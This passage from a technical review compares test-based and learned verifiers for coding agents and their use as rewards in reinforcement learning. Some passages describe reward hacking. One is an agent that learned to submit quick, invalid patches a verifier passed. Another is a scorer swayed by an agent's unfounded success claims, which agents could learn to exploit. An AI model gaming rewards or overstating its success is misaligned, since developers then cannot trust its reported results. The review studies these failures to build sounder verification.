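One cause of such errors is that the model writing the tests can share the misunderstanding of the model writing the patch. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verification Trap*, using short exercises that ask for a single function. They added a false statement to each description, left the hidden tests unchanged, and had the models write 64 candidate programs and the tests for choosing among them. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of exercises, the share of exercises where the final choice was correct fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. Much of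 this drop came from worse candidates, but the share where a correct candidate existed and was not chosen also rose, from 4.7% to 12.0%.

When the test writer's prompt contained a false statement, the generated tests included fewer of the inputs that would have contradicted it. When He and colleagues removed the statement from that prompt only and kept the candidate programs the same, selection with the generated tests missed fewer correct programs. Running the code therefore protects a verifier from being swayed by a confident explanation of a patch, but not from a mistake that the test writer shares.

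### Training models to write better tests

Supporters of execution can reply that these are failings of particular test writers and that training can correct them. Mohsin and colleagues addressed tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed. Their agent runs its own test with the patch applied and again with the patch undone. If the test passes both times, the patch gets no credit and the agent looks elsewhere in the code. A search guided mainly by this check resolved 52.8% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and took less than half as many steps. Without the double run, it resolved 47.4%.

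The double run doesn't catch tests that are too lenient. A test of `'1.5 MB'` fails without patch B and passes with it, so B gets full credit. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) lists several gaps of this kind, including tests that check only for an exception and tests that cover only one of the affected input types. It measures them by generating 280 mostly faulty patches per task and running the tests on each.

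Mohsin and colleagues used faulty patches as training material. For each training issue, the model writes a patch and a test $T$ containing several assertions. A program then makes variants of the patch by rule, for example by shifting a boundary or changing a value, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes subtler ones. The variants that fail the hidden tests form a set $S$ of known wrong patches, along with any failed patches from the model's other attempts at the issue. The reward for the test is

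$$\text{VERIF} = \frac{|\text{Kill}(T)|}{|S|} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{Kill}(T) = S] + h(T)$$

where $\text{Kill}(T)$ is the part of $S$ that the test catches. The first term is the share of wrong patches caught, and the second is a bonus for catching them all. The last term, $h(T)$, compares the test's verdict on the model's own patch with that of the hidden tests. It is −0.5 if the test passes a patch that they fail, −0.25 if it fails a patch that they pass, and 0 if they agree.

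A wrong patch counts as caught only when an assertion fails, so the model gains nothing by writing a test that crashes. The model also receives a larger reward, with a weight of 3, when its own patch passes the hidden tests, so a correct patch always earns more than an incorrect one, however good the test. Training gives extra credit to the assertions that catch wrong patches. If several assertions catch the same patch, they share the credit, which discourages the model from repeating a check.

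This reward trains the model to write tests that agree with the hidden tests, even when the hidden tests are wrong. The program might make a variant like patch B from patch A. But in the invented example B passes the hidden tests, so it would never enter $S$, and the model would earn nothing for testing it with `'1.5 GB'`. If patch C came from another attempt at the issue, it would enter $S$, and the model would earn credit for a test that rejects a correct fix.

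The results on the 270 test issues are good all the same:

| Model | One attempt | Verifier's choice among eight | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 33.5% | 46.7% |
| After imitation training | 35.2% | 38.5% | 51.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.5% | 60.7% |

Rewarding correct patches alone took the model to 39.6%, which accounts for more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning in the first column. The reward for tests and the credit for assertions added the remaining 3.4 points, or about nine issues. They had a much larger effect on the tests themselves. When Mohsin and colleagues ran the tests on a fixed collection of patches, they rejected 87.4% of the wrong patches, up from 73.0%, and accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 72%, so the tests had become more accurate and not just stricter. The median test contained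 no assertions before training and 11 afterwards.

Even so, only 41.7% of the patches that passed the trained model's tests were correct, up from 26.8%. Taken with the rejection and acceptance rates, this suggests that roughly nine in ten of the patches tested were wrong, so even a low false-acceptance rate let through more wrong patches than correct ones. The trained model's tests caught 91% of the faults introduced by the rules used in training, but only 74% of the wrong patches that other systems wrote while trying to fix the issue. The 74% figure is the better guide to real use, where wrong patches are failed attempts at a fix.

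The training also raised single-attempt scores on two other benchmarks compared with imitation training alone, from 24.2% to 31.8% on SWE-PolyBench and from 15.7% to 20.2% on SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the model resolved none of the 113 tasks before or after the training.

Two other projects train on how well tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. *ExecCritic* (2026) runs each generated test on up to eight labelled patches and bases the reward on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct patches accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. This gives equal weight to accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones, which seems sensible given how many correct patches GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected. In a side experiment, Mohsin and colleagues added a penalty for individual assertions that rejected correct patches, and the share of correct patches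 accepted rose from 78% to 84%.

Lu and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They chose examples of test writing by how well the tests distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on those examples. Training roughly tripled the share of tasks on which the model's tests classified every patch correctly. The model also became better at repairing code.

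### What it costs to run the code

Execution-based training typically runs each attempt in a fresh container, which critics consider a serious burden. *SWE-World* (2026), which proposes training without containers, describes them as heavy on memory, processors and storage and as a frequent cause of unstable training. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), the container images take up 295 GB for the SWE-smith tasks and 605 GB for SWE-bench Verified. Its system still runs the tests but isolates attempts without full containers, which reduces the storage to 13.5 GB and 89 GB. Much of the storage is therefore due to how the runtime is packaged rather than to running the tests.

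Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) estimated the running time in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes for agents, so they have an interest in the subject. They ran the same fixed commands on four kinds of infrastructure, from single containers to cloud virtual machines. The time to start a new environment varied by a factor of up to 110. The time for an attempt of 150 actions varied much less, from 23.4 seconds on the fastest infrastructure to 42.5 on the slowest, excluding the model's thinking time and the final scoring. A million attempts would take 6,495 hours of machine time on the fastest and 11,811 on the slowest. At these rates, one of NVIDIA's training steps with 1,024 attempts would need about 7 to 12 hours of machine time, spread over many machines. The realistic workload in the study used a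 small Python library, and large projects with slow tests would take longer.

Scoring an attempt takes little time compared with the attempt itself. In an experiment with 7,680 attempts, *Dockerless* (2026) found that an attempt lasted 2,308 seconds on average and that scoring added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the verifier. The slowest of the three verifiers, a model that explores the repository without running the code, took longer than running the tests. Replacing the tests with a learned scorer would therefore save very little time in this kind of training.

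Switching to an execution-free verifier wouldn't remove the need for containers, because a coding agent runs commands throughout its attempt and something has to execute them. Once a container is running for the agent, running the hidden tests takes only one more command. To do without the container, developers have to replace the command outputs as well as the score. SWE-World does this with a model that predicts what the commands would have returned. The difficulty of running tests is a much stronger objection for the many projects whose runtime nobody has managed to build, where hidden tests may exist but cannot run.

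## The case for scoring without running the code

An execution-free verifier can read a project's code, issues and fixes even when nobody can install the project. Such projects are common because automated setup often fails, and many private and older codebases also lack usable tests. Agents can still work on them. *Dockerless* describes a trial in which four leading models attempted benchmark tasks on a bare Linux system with the project's code but none of the libraries it needs. Their average resolve rate was 7.1 percentage points lower than with a full runtime, and GPT-5.4's was only three to four points lower. *SWE-World* collected 16,550 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building a runtime for any of them, while SWE-Gym's tasks come from 11 repositories.

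A learned score also carries more detail than a pass or fail. If generated tests leave patches A, B and C tied, as they can in the `parse_size` example, a scorer that gives A 0.86, C 0.81 and B 0.42 breaks the tie. Group-relative training can also use continuous scores to learn from a group in which every attempt failed, by favouring the attempt that came closest.

An execution-free scorer can distinguish between attempts that all fail the tests, but how much this helps training depends on whether small score differences reflect patch quality. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences can produce large advantages. Suppose eight attempts all fail, and a scorer gives seven of them 0.02 and the other 0.05. The higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as the only passing attempt in a group of eight scored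 by tests. If the extra 0.03 reflects a better patch, the model learns from a group that would have provided no signal with test-based rewards. But the scorer may have responded to something irrelevant, such as a more cheerful closing message, and the model would then learn to write cheerful messages.

### How a model scores a trajectory

Most execution-free verifiers follow the method of Pan and colleagues. A program writes out the issue and the agent's thoughts, commands and outputs as one long document, often adds the final patch, and asks whether the agent resolved the request. The model has to answer YES or NO. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, and the score uses two of these probabilities:

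$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Developers train the model on trajectories that end in YES if the patch passed the hidden tests and in NO if it failed.

Jain and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Using it to choose among 26 attempts gave a score of 42.8% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 43.7% from using their generated tests. A version trained to judge from the final patch alone reached 37.6%, only about three points above the agent's single-attempt score of 34.4%.

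Whether a patch is correct depends on the patch alone, so the scorer that sees the full trajectory must be getting useful hints from the rest of it. Jain and colleagues suspect that these hints come from the agent's thoughts. They looked at the scorer's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word, when it answered. In one case, the scorer accepted a wrong attempt at an issue in the mathematics library SymPy, and the two passages with the highest average attention were the agent's reports of success. One began "Great! The fix works." and the other listed the steps the agent had completed, including the handling of edge cases.

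Patch D's trajectory ends in much the same way. A scorer that relies on such passages could rank D above a correct patch whose agent expressed doubts.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it comes from one trajectory and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. The drop from 42.8% to 37.6% could also have another explanation, since a trajectory contains the outputs of the commands the agent ran, often including its own tests, and those outputs are real evidence about the patch. A better experiment would be to rewrite only the agent's closing claims and see whether the score changes.

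Even a modest bias of this kind matters more in reinforcement learning than in selection, because the agent can learn to raise its score by rewording its closing message, which is much easier than fixing a bug.

### Two scorers with the same selection gain

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that a scorer can be good at choosing among attempts and still fail as a reward. They trained two early scorers on 20,000 trajectories each. One learned from several agents' attempts at tasks from several collections, with two successes for every failure. The other learned from an outside model's attempts at tasks from SWE-rebench alone, with four failures for every success. When used to choose among attempts, the mixed-data scorer added 4.7 percentage points and the narrow-data scorer added 4.5. When used as a reward, the mixed-data scorer led to steady improvement, while training with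 the narrow-data scorer became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses every score. Shum and colleagues therefore propose two further measures. The first is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

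The other is expected calibration error (ECE), which checks whether the scores are right as probabilities. Of all attempts that score about 0.7, about 70% should succeed. To calculate the ECE, one sorts $n$ attempts into bins $B_1$ to $B_M$ by score and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\operatorname{acc}$ is the share of successes in a bin and $\operatorname{conf}$ is the bin's average score. Shum and colleagues use ten bins. Lower values are better.

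Two invented scorers for patches A to D show how these measures can differ even when both scorers select the same patch. The advantages are what GRPO would calculate from the scores.

| Patch | Correct? | Scorer 1 | Advantage | Scorer 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | +1.1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| C | Yes | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.2 | −1.7 |
| B | No | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| D | No | 0.1 | −1.3 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

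Both scorers choose A, so they are equally good at selection. Scorer 1 correctly orders all four pairs of a correct and an incorrect patch, for an AUC of 1. Scorer 2 correctly orders only the two pairs that include A, for an AUC of 0.5.

Two bins, split at 0.5, are enough to calculate the ECE here. Scorer 1's upper bin holds A and C, with an average score of 0.85 and 100% correct, a gap of 0.15. Its lower bin holds B and D, with an average score of 0.2 and none correct, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the patches, so the ECE is 0.175. Scorer 2 has three patches in its upper bin, with an average score of 0.8 and a third correct, and only C in its lower bin, which gives an ECE of 0.55. Used as a reward, Scorer 2 would push the model towards the useless patch D and strongly away from the correct patch C.

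The AUCs of the two real scorers differed by 0.095, and the mixed-data scorer's expected calibration error was about a third of the narrow-data scorer's. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, the narrow-data scorer gave some successful attempts low scores and some failed ones high scores.

This is a good reason not to choose a reward by its selection results alone. It is harder to say why one run collapsed. The scorers' training data differed in the ratio of successes to failures, the agents and the task collections. When Shum and colleagues varied these separately, none of the corresponding changes lowered the AUC by more than about 0.03, and using SWE-rebench alone slightly raised it, so the separate effects don't add up to 0.095.

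The role of calibration is also doubtful. Shum and colleagues support it with a derivation showing that calibrated scores produce the right update on average in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, where the score directly multiplies each update. But they trained with a relative of GRPO that, like GRPO, compares scores within a group, which cancels many calibration errors. For example, halving all of scorer 1's scores and then adding 0.5 would raise its ECE from 0.175 to 0.26 without changing any advantage.

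AUC has a similar weakness, because Shum and colleagues calculate it over all 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks together. A scorer that gave every attempt at a task the same score, equal to the task's success rate, would be perfectly calibrated and could have a high AUC. But the model would learn nothing from it, because the rewards within each group would be equal. An AUC calculated within each task and then averaged would be a better guide to group-relative training.

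### Data, balance and length

Shum and colleagues used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, for their final scorer, SWE-RM. They collected more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000 from roughly 170 repositories. Jain and colleagues had trained their scorer on 3,321 trajectories from ten repositories.

The amount of training data made a large difference. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse at selection as the number of attempts grew, because every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to receive an abnormally high score, and one such score is enough to fail the task. Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and only slightly after that. Calibration kept improving, with the ECE falling from 0.481 with 500 trajectories to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

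Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures while holding the total constant. They tested the resulting scorers on 32 attempts per task by two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
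| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

They recommend a 2:1 ratio of successful to failed training attempts. The ratio hardly affects selection, and its effect on calibration probably comes largely from base rates. At 1:8, only 11% of the training attempts succeeded, so the scorer learned to assign low probabilities of success. Max succeeds in 67% of its attempts, and the 56-point difference is close to the measured ECE of 0.541. At 2:1, two thirds of the training attempts succeeded, which happens to match Max's success rate. This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that 1:1 should work best for Flash, and it doesn't. Still, 2:1 may not be right for an agent that succeeds one time in five.

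Trajectory length is a more basic obstacle. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments, and a trajectory that exceeds the limit gets no score. A scorer could read 12.5% of Max's trajectories with the 32,000-token limit that Pan and Jain and their colleagues used, 88.3% with 64,000 and 99.5% with 128,000. At 16,000 tokens, almost nothing fitted and Best@32 was 66.8%, the same as choosing at random. It rose to 67.4% at 32,000, 70.6% at 64,000 and 73.0% at 128,000. Doubling the limit again to 256,000 made only about 80 more of the 16,000 trajectories readable but added seven more solved tasks, so part of that gain may be noise.

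The finished scorer compares well with earlier verifiers on the same attempts:

| Verifier | Kind | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned score | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Learned score | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Learned score | 62.0% | 74.6% |

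(DeepSWE-Preview is an open coding agent from 2025, not the benchmark called DeepSWE.) This table is the best evidence for execution-free selection. SWE-RM beats the better set of generated tests by seven points with both models, though some of the other verifiers do worse than using no verifier. Part of SWE-RM's lead over the older scorers comes from its longer reading limit, since SWE-Gym's scorer stops at 32,000 tokens and DeepSWE-Preview's at 76,000. The test writers were also weaker than today's, so the table doesn't show that a learned score would beat tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

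### Learning from the tests' mistakes

The main objection to learned scorers is that their labels come from running tests. Shum and colleagues ran the hidden tests on every patch and labelled the trajectory YES if the patch passed. They mention only the fail-to-pass tests. If they didn't also use the pass-to-pass tests, a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else would have been labelled YES too. Because the scorer learns to predict test results, it may be a poor imitation of an execution-based verifier, with that verifier's errors and some new ones.

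Shum and colleagues accept that the labels are noisy. They removed every task that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. They expect a model trained on enough varied data to learn a "denoised" signal of correctness, which seems partly right.

Errors without a pattern tend to average out. Nothing in patch C's trajectory indicates that a hidden test requires the words "unknown unit 'XB'". Most patches that look like C will have passed in other projects, so a scorer may well give C a high score. That score would be correct, even though the hidden tests wrongly reject C.

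Systematic errors don't average out. If developers rarely test any unit except the one in the issue, patches like B will be labeled YES in many projects, and the scorer will learn to accept half-finished fixes. Removing unsolved tasks doesn't help with these errors, because a task with a false acceptance counts as solved.

The results can't show which effect is larger, because SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests determine which attempts count as correct in every AUC, ECE and selection figure above. A scorer would lose credit for rightly choosing C and gain credit for having learned the habits of test writers. The seven-point lead shows that SWE-RM predicts hidden-test results better than those generated tests did. Finding out whether it is also better at recognising correct patches would require comparing its scores with careful human judgements.

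Execution-free verifiers can still depend on a runtime for their training labels. SWE-RM needs none to score a patch, but its training data came from tasks with working runtimes. It is unknown whether SWE-RM is equally accurate on projects that nobody can install, and this is difficult to measure because those projects have no test results to compare its scores with.

### Scorers that can see the reference patch

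Several verifiers use the developers' own fix as a reference, which is available during training even if the project won't run. They judge only the final patch, so an announcement like the one in patch D's trajectory can't influence them. A new issue has no such fix, so these verifiers can't choose among attempts in ordinary use.

SWE-RL (2025), by Wei and colleagues, takes the simplest approach and rewards a patch for resembling the text of the reference patch. This requires neither a runtime nor a second model. According to Jain and colleagues, the resulting 70-billion-parameter model reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, although tests helped to choose among 500 attempts per task. Text similarity can underrate a correct patch because a bug can have many correct fixes. *Dockerless* describes an example from the plotting library Matplotlib in which the developers introduced a helper variable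 and the agent wrote the same logic as an inline condition. The agent's patch passes the hidden tests, but its text similarity to the reference is only 0.468. A wrong patch could also score well. For example, patch B could copy the developer's lines almost exactly, add one condition that limits them to MB, and score higher than C.

The verifier in *SWE-World* predicts what the tests would report. Its input includes the issue, the reference patch, the agent's patch and the code of the hidden tests. It reasons through the tests, writes a simulated test report, and ends with a score of 0 or 1. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, matched the real test results on 77.0% of patches. Of the patches it passed, 22% failed the real tests. GLM-4.7, a general model without this training, matched the real results on 76.8%, so the special training gave almost no advantage over it at that size.

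The reasoning step was essential. In a smaller experiment, it raised agreement from 57.8% to 71.2%. In reinforcement learning, training with the reasoning verifier remained stable and raised the agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. When the verifier skipped the reasoning, the agent's trajectories became abruptly shorter after about 20 training steps. The agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the verifier passed. This is a clearer case of a learned reward failing than the collapse Shum and colleagues saw, because it shows how the agent exploited the verifier.

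*SWE-World* also reports 68.2% when its verifier chooses among eight attempts, compared with 59.4% for Jain and colleagues' scorer on the same attempts. But the paper says the verifier's input includes the hidden tests and the reference patch, and doesn't say that they are withheld when it chooses among attempts. Jain and colleagues' scorer receives neither. The 68.2% is therefore not a fair estimate of how well the method could do on a new issue.

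The verifier in *Dockerless* works most like a careful human reviewer. It is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that receives the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix has to take effect and what else it could break. A copy of the model investigates each question by searching the repository with read-only commands. The verifier then uses the answers to produce a 1 or a 0, which the researchers convert into a score in the same way as YES and NO. In the Matplotlib example, the model's searches showed that the patch covers both axes, and the verifier scored it 0.996, whereas DeepSWE-Preview's scorer gave it 0.035.

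This verifier's AUC was 0.810 on attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, half of which were successful. The best earlier trained scorer, DeepSWE-Preview's, reached 0.667, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.759 without special training. The verifier's AUC was still 0.783 with no questions, so most of its lead over the earlier scorers doesn't come from exploring the repository. A large part of the lead probably comes from the reference patch, which those scorers don't see. AUCs from different studies are hard to compare. SWE-Gym's scorer has an AUC of 0.61 here, but 0.78 on the Flash attempts that Shum and colleagues used.

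The training results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The team took 16,000 trajectories from agents working without project runtimes and trained a Qwen model on different selections of them. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the model resolved 41.3% of tasks both before training and after training on all 16,000. Training on a random quarter raised this to 44.3%, and training on the quarter that the verifier scored highest raised it to 47.7%. Training on a set of the same size from agents with full runtimes gave 48.3%. The learned scores therefore did almost as well as full runtimes for choosing training examples.

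Reinforcement learning came next:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE-Preview's scorer | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| The exploring verifier | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Hidden tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The researchers' verifier works nearly as well as running the tests, as they conclude, but running the tests added only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.4 on SWE-bench Pro. On 500 tasks, the standard error of one score is about two points. When even the best reward adds so little, we can't learn much about the others from the experiment.

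This verifier's training also makes it prone to repeating the tests' mistakes. A stronger model, GLM-5, wrote the example questions, investigations and verdicts, and the researchers kept only the examples whose verdict matched the hidden tests. Patch C is correct but fails those tests, so an example accepting it would be thrown out, while one rejecting it would be kept. The verifier would then learn both the wrong verdict and the bad argument for it. A scorer trained only to answer YES or NO would learn the wrong verdict without the argument.

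### What it costs to read a trajectory

Execution-free verifiers avoid running containers, but they still have to process very long texts. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LatentSift* for DeepSWE-Preview with 16 attempts per task. Producing the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per task, and reading them with a learned scorer took about the same number again. Generating tests as well raised the verification total to about 1,050,000 tokens, more than producing the attempts took.

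Scoring is somewhat less work than token counts suggest, because an agent must write its tokens one after another, while a scorer processes its whole input in parallel and writes a single word. Shum and colleagues estimate that a 256,000-token limit needs about twice the graphics memory of a 32,000-token limit, an amount two A100 processors can supply. The extra reading adds up when scoring 16 attempts at every issue, but it takes little time compared with running the agent in reinforcement learning.

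Han and colleagues avoid much of it by reusing the agent's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token it reads or writes. They store these for 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed trajectories from training, with separate sets for the agent's reasoning, the outputs it saw and its commands. For each step of a new attempt, they find the nearest stored state from a success and the nearest from a failure. The step counts in the attempt's favour if the state from the success is closer, and later steps count more. An attempt ranks highly only if all three sets favour it. They average this ranking with one from a simple trained scorer that also uses the hidden states, and discard the lower half of the attempts. The workflow's tests then remove more attempts, and the usual scorer reads only those that remain.

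Across several agents, this method cut the tokens used for learned scoring by 67% to 81%. DeepSWE-Preview's selection result was 60.06%, compared with 59.26% for the original workflow. The difference is only four tasks, so it is best treated as a tie. With the R2E-Gym agent, the filter reached 47.7%, slightly above that agent's own scorer (46.6%) but below DeepSWE-Preview's scorer (49.7%). The method needs access to the agent's hidden states, so it works for open models that developers run themselves but not for models that companies offer only as an online service.

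## The case for combining the two

Generated tests and learned scorers tend to go wrong on different patches. A correct patch and a nearly correct one often pass the same number of generated tests, while a learned scorer can rate a broken patch highly because the agent that wrote it sounded confident. Jain and colleagues combined the two to offset these weaknesses, and called the result a hybrid verifier. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose a successful patch for 51.0% of issues, compared with about 43% for either kind of verifier alone.

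### How the combined score works

The learned scorer reads all K attempts at an issue, and the verifier keeps the $n$ attempts with the highest learned scores. It then adds each remaining attempt's learned score to the number of generated tests its patch passes:

$$s_k = \begin{cases} s_k^{\text{learned}} + s_k^{\text{tests}} & \text{if attempt } k \text{ has one of the } n \text{ highest learned scores} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

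The project's existing tests still filter the patches, but this filter now compares only the $n$ patches that the scorer keeps. If the filter ran before the scorer, it might favour a single patch that the scorer then discards, and every remaining patch would have a test score of zero.

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, and each passed test adds a whole point. One extra passed test therefore outweighs any difference in learned scores, so the learned score only breaks ties among the $n$ remaining attempts.

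Suppose the testing agent writes ten tests for the invented `parse_size` issue. Three use whole numbers, five use decimal MB values, and two have bugs that make them fail on every patch. All four patches pass the existing tests this time, and $n$ is 3.

| Patch | Tests passed (of 10) | Learned score | Sum | Among the top three learned scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 8 | 0.81 | 8.81 | Yes |
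| B, decimals for MB only | 8 | 0.74 | 8.74 | No |
| C, correct with other wording | 8 | 0.77 | 8.77 | Yes |
| D, does not work | 3 | 0.90 | 3.90 | Yes |

The tests alone leave A, B and C tied, and the scorer alone picks D, whose agent said it had succeeded. Combining the two picks A, with a score of 8.81.

A would also win here without the top-$n$ step, which matters only when a test is toxic. Suppose we replace one of the whole-number tests with one that expects `'1.5 GB'` to raise an error. B and D pass it, while A and C fail. The counts are now 7 for A and C, 8 for B and 3 for D. Without the top-$n$ step, B beats A by 8.74 to 7.81. With the step, B has already dropped out, so A wins.

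This works only because the scorer ranked B last. If B's learned score had been 0.78, B would have replaced C and beaten A by 8.78 to 7.81. A smaller $n$ is also risky, since with $n = 1$ only D would remain. Han and colleagues, who reran this kind of workflow, keep half of the attempts, with a minimum of three. With 16 attempts by DeepSWE-Preview, the scorer's half left out every successful patch on 2.6% of the issues that had at least one, compared with 6.8% for a random half.

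### Where the gain comes from

Jain and colleagues applied their verifiers to the same 26 attempts per issue. Combining the tests and the scorer achieved 55% of the improvement that perfect selection would have, compared with 31% for the tests alone and 28% for the scorer alone.

Its lead over the tests is 7.3 points, or about 36 issues. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two methods had got different results on 100 of the 500 issues, the standard error of the difference would be only about two points.

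Removing or replacing parts of the combination shows how much each contributes:

| Verifier | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Learned scorer and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Learned scorer, existing tests and Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Full combination without the top-$n$ step | 49.8% |
| Full combination | 51.0% |

The project's existing tests account for more than half of the gain over the scorer alone (4.6 of 8.2 points). They also work better with the learned scorer (47.4%) than with the generated tests (43.7%). The generated tests still add 3.6 points when the scorer is also used, but the agent that writes them contributes less to the improvement than is commonly believed.

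The top-$n$ step adds 1.2 points, or six issues. Jain and colleagues think it helps by limiting the damage from toxic tests, as in the example, but six issues could easily be luck. Using their own testing agent instead of Agentless adds 2.2 points.

Generating more tests can be a better use of computing time than making more attempts at a fix. In one comparison, going from 16 to 21 attempts per issue raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the testing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually take much less computing time than attempts at a fix. This makes sense if many patches are tied, because a new test can separate them, whereas another attempt may only add one more tied patch.

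### Results with other and stronger agents

Han and colleagues did the closest rerun of the method, reaching 46.6% with the R2E-Gym agent and 16 attempts. Jain and colleagues had reported 49.4% with the same number of attempts. Han and colleagues generated only one set of tests per issue, which may explain part of the difference. The workflow also runs with better agents, including DeepSWE-Preview and CWM, an open model from Meta, and it reached 54.2% with CWM. But these results don't confirm the gain from combining, because the experiments didn't compare the combination with tests alone or a scorer alone.

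One of their controls raises doubts about what the scorer contributes to the first stage, the top-$n$ selection. They replaced the scorer in that stage with a crude rule that keeps the half of the attempts with the fewest steps, but still used it to make the final choice. With the R2E-Gym agent, the crude rule reached 47.6%, a point higher than the scorer. With DeepSWE-Preview it reached 58.4%, about a point lower. Much of the benefit of the top-$n$ selection may therefore come from discarding long, unproductive attempts.

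*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. Its execution-free verifier is a rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes after exploring the project. The rubric lists items that a good patch should satisfy, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a patch and marks each item as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of items met. When choosing among 16 attempts by a Qwen coding model, the rubrics picked a successful patch for 54.2% of issues, compared with 49.0% for tests written by Claude. In a brief side experiment, aggregating the rubric and test scores did better than using either alone. This supports the general idea with a different scorer, although the agent, which resolved 39.6% of issues in one attempt, was only slightly stronger than R2E-Gym's.

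For 16 attempts at each issue, writing and applying the rubric cost $0.29, and the tests cost $0.52. Using both would cost about $0.81, a small price if the gain holds up.

Other results suggest that tests may add less to a scorer that is already good enough. In selection experiments by Shum and colleagues, SWE-RM alone beat the best generated tests by seven points. They did not try combining the two, so their results don't show whether the combination would have done better.

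Stronger agents also leave less room for any verifier to improve results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a trial with one attempt per issue from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, and at least one of them succeeded on 84.4% of issues. Choosing among the attempts with a learned verifier gave 78.2%, only seven issues more than Claude Opus 4.5 solved alone. Perfect selection would have added another 6.2 points, so combining verifiers could not have repeated the 7.3-point gain over the better single verifier with these attempts. More attempts per issue would leave more room for improvement.

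Better test writers could also change the balance between tests and scorers, but they still need to improve a great deal. After the training by Lu and colleagues, their Qwen model's tests rejected every sampled wrong patch on only 25.7% of tasks, compared with 13.7% when they chose the training examples by whether the tests reproduced the bug. At least one wrong patch still passed on the other three quarters of tasks, so a scorer is still useful.

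### The combined reward in training

Shum and colleagues carried the idea over to reinforcement learning, where the hidden tests are available and nobody has to generate any. Their reward for an attempt adds SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a fixed amount that depends on the outcome:

$$r = s^{\text{learned}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

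The researchers started from a Qwen model that had already been trained by imitation and was the same size as SWE-RM. The Qwen model made 16 attempts at each task, with up to 100 turns per attempt. The tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, excluding those that were too easy or too hard.

The model trained with the combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. The tests-only model improved slowly and levelled off early. Training with the learned score alone produced faster progress at first but weaker improvement later. Shum and colleagues attribute the faster start to the score being continuous and the weaker later improvement to its errors.

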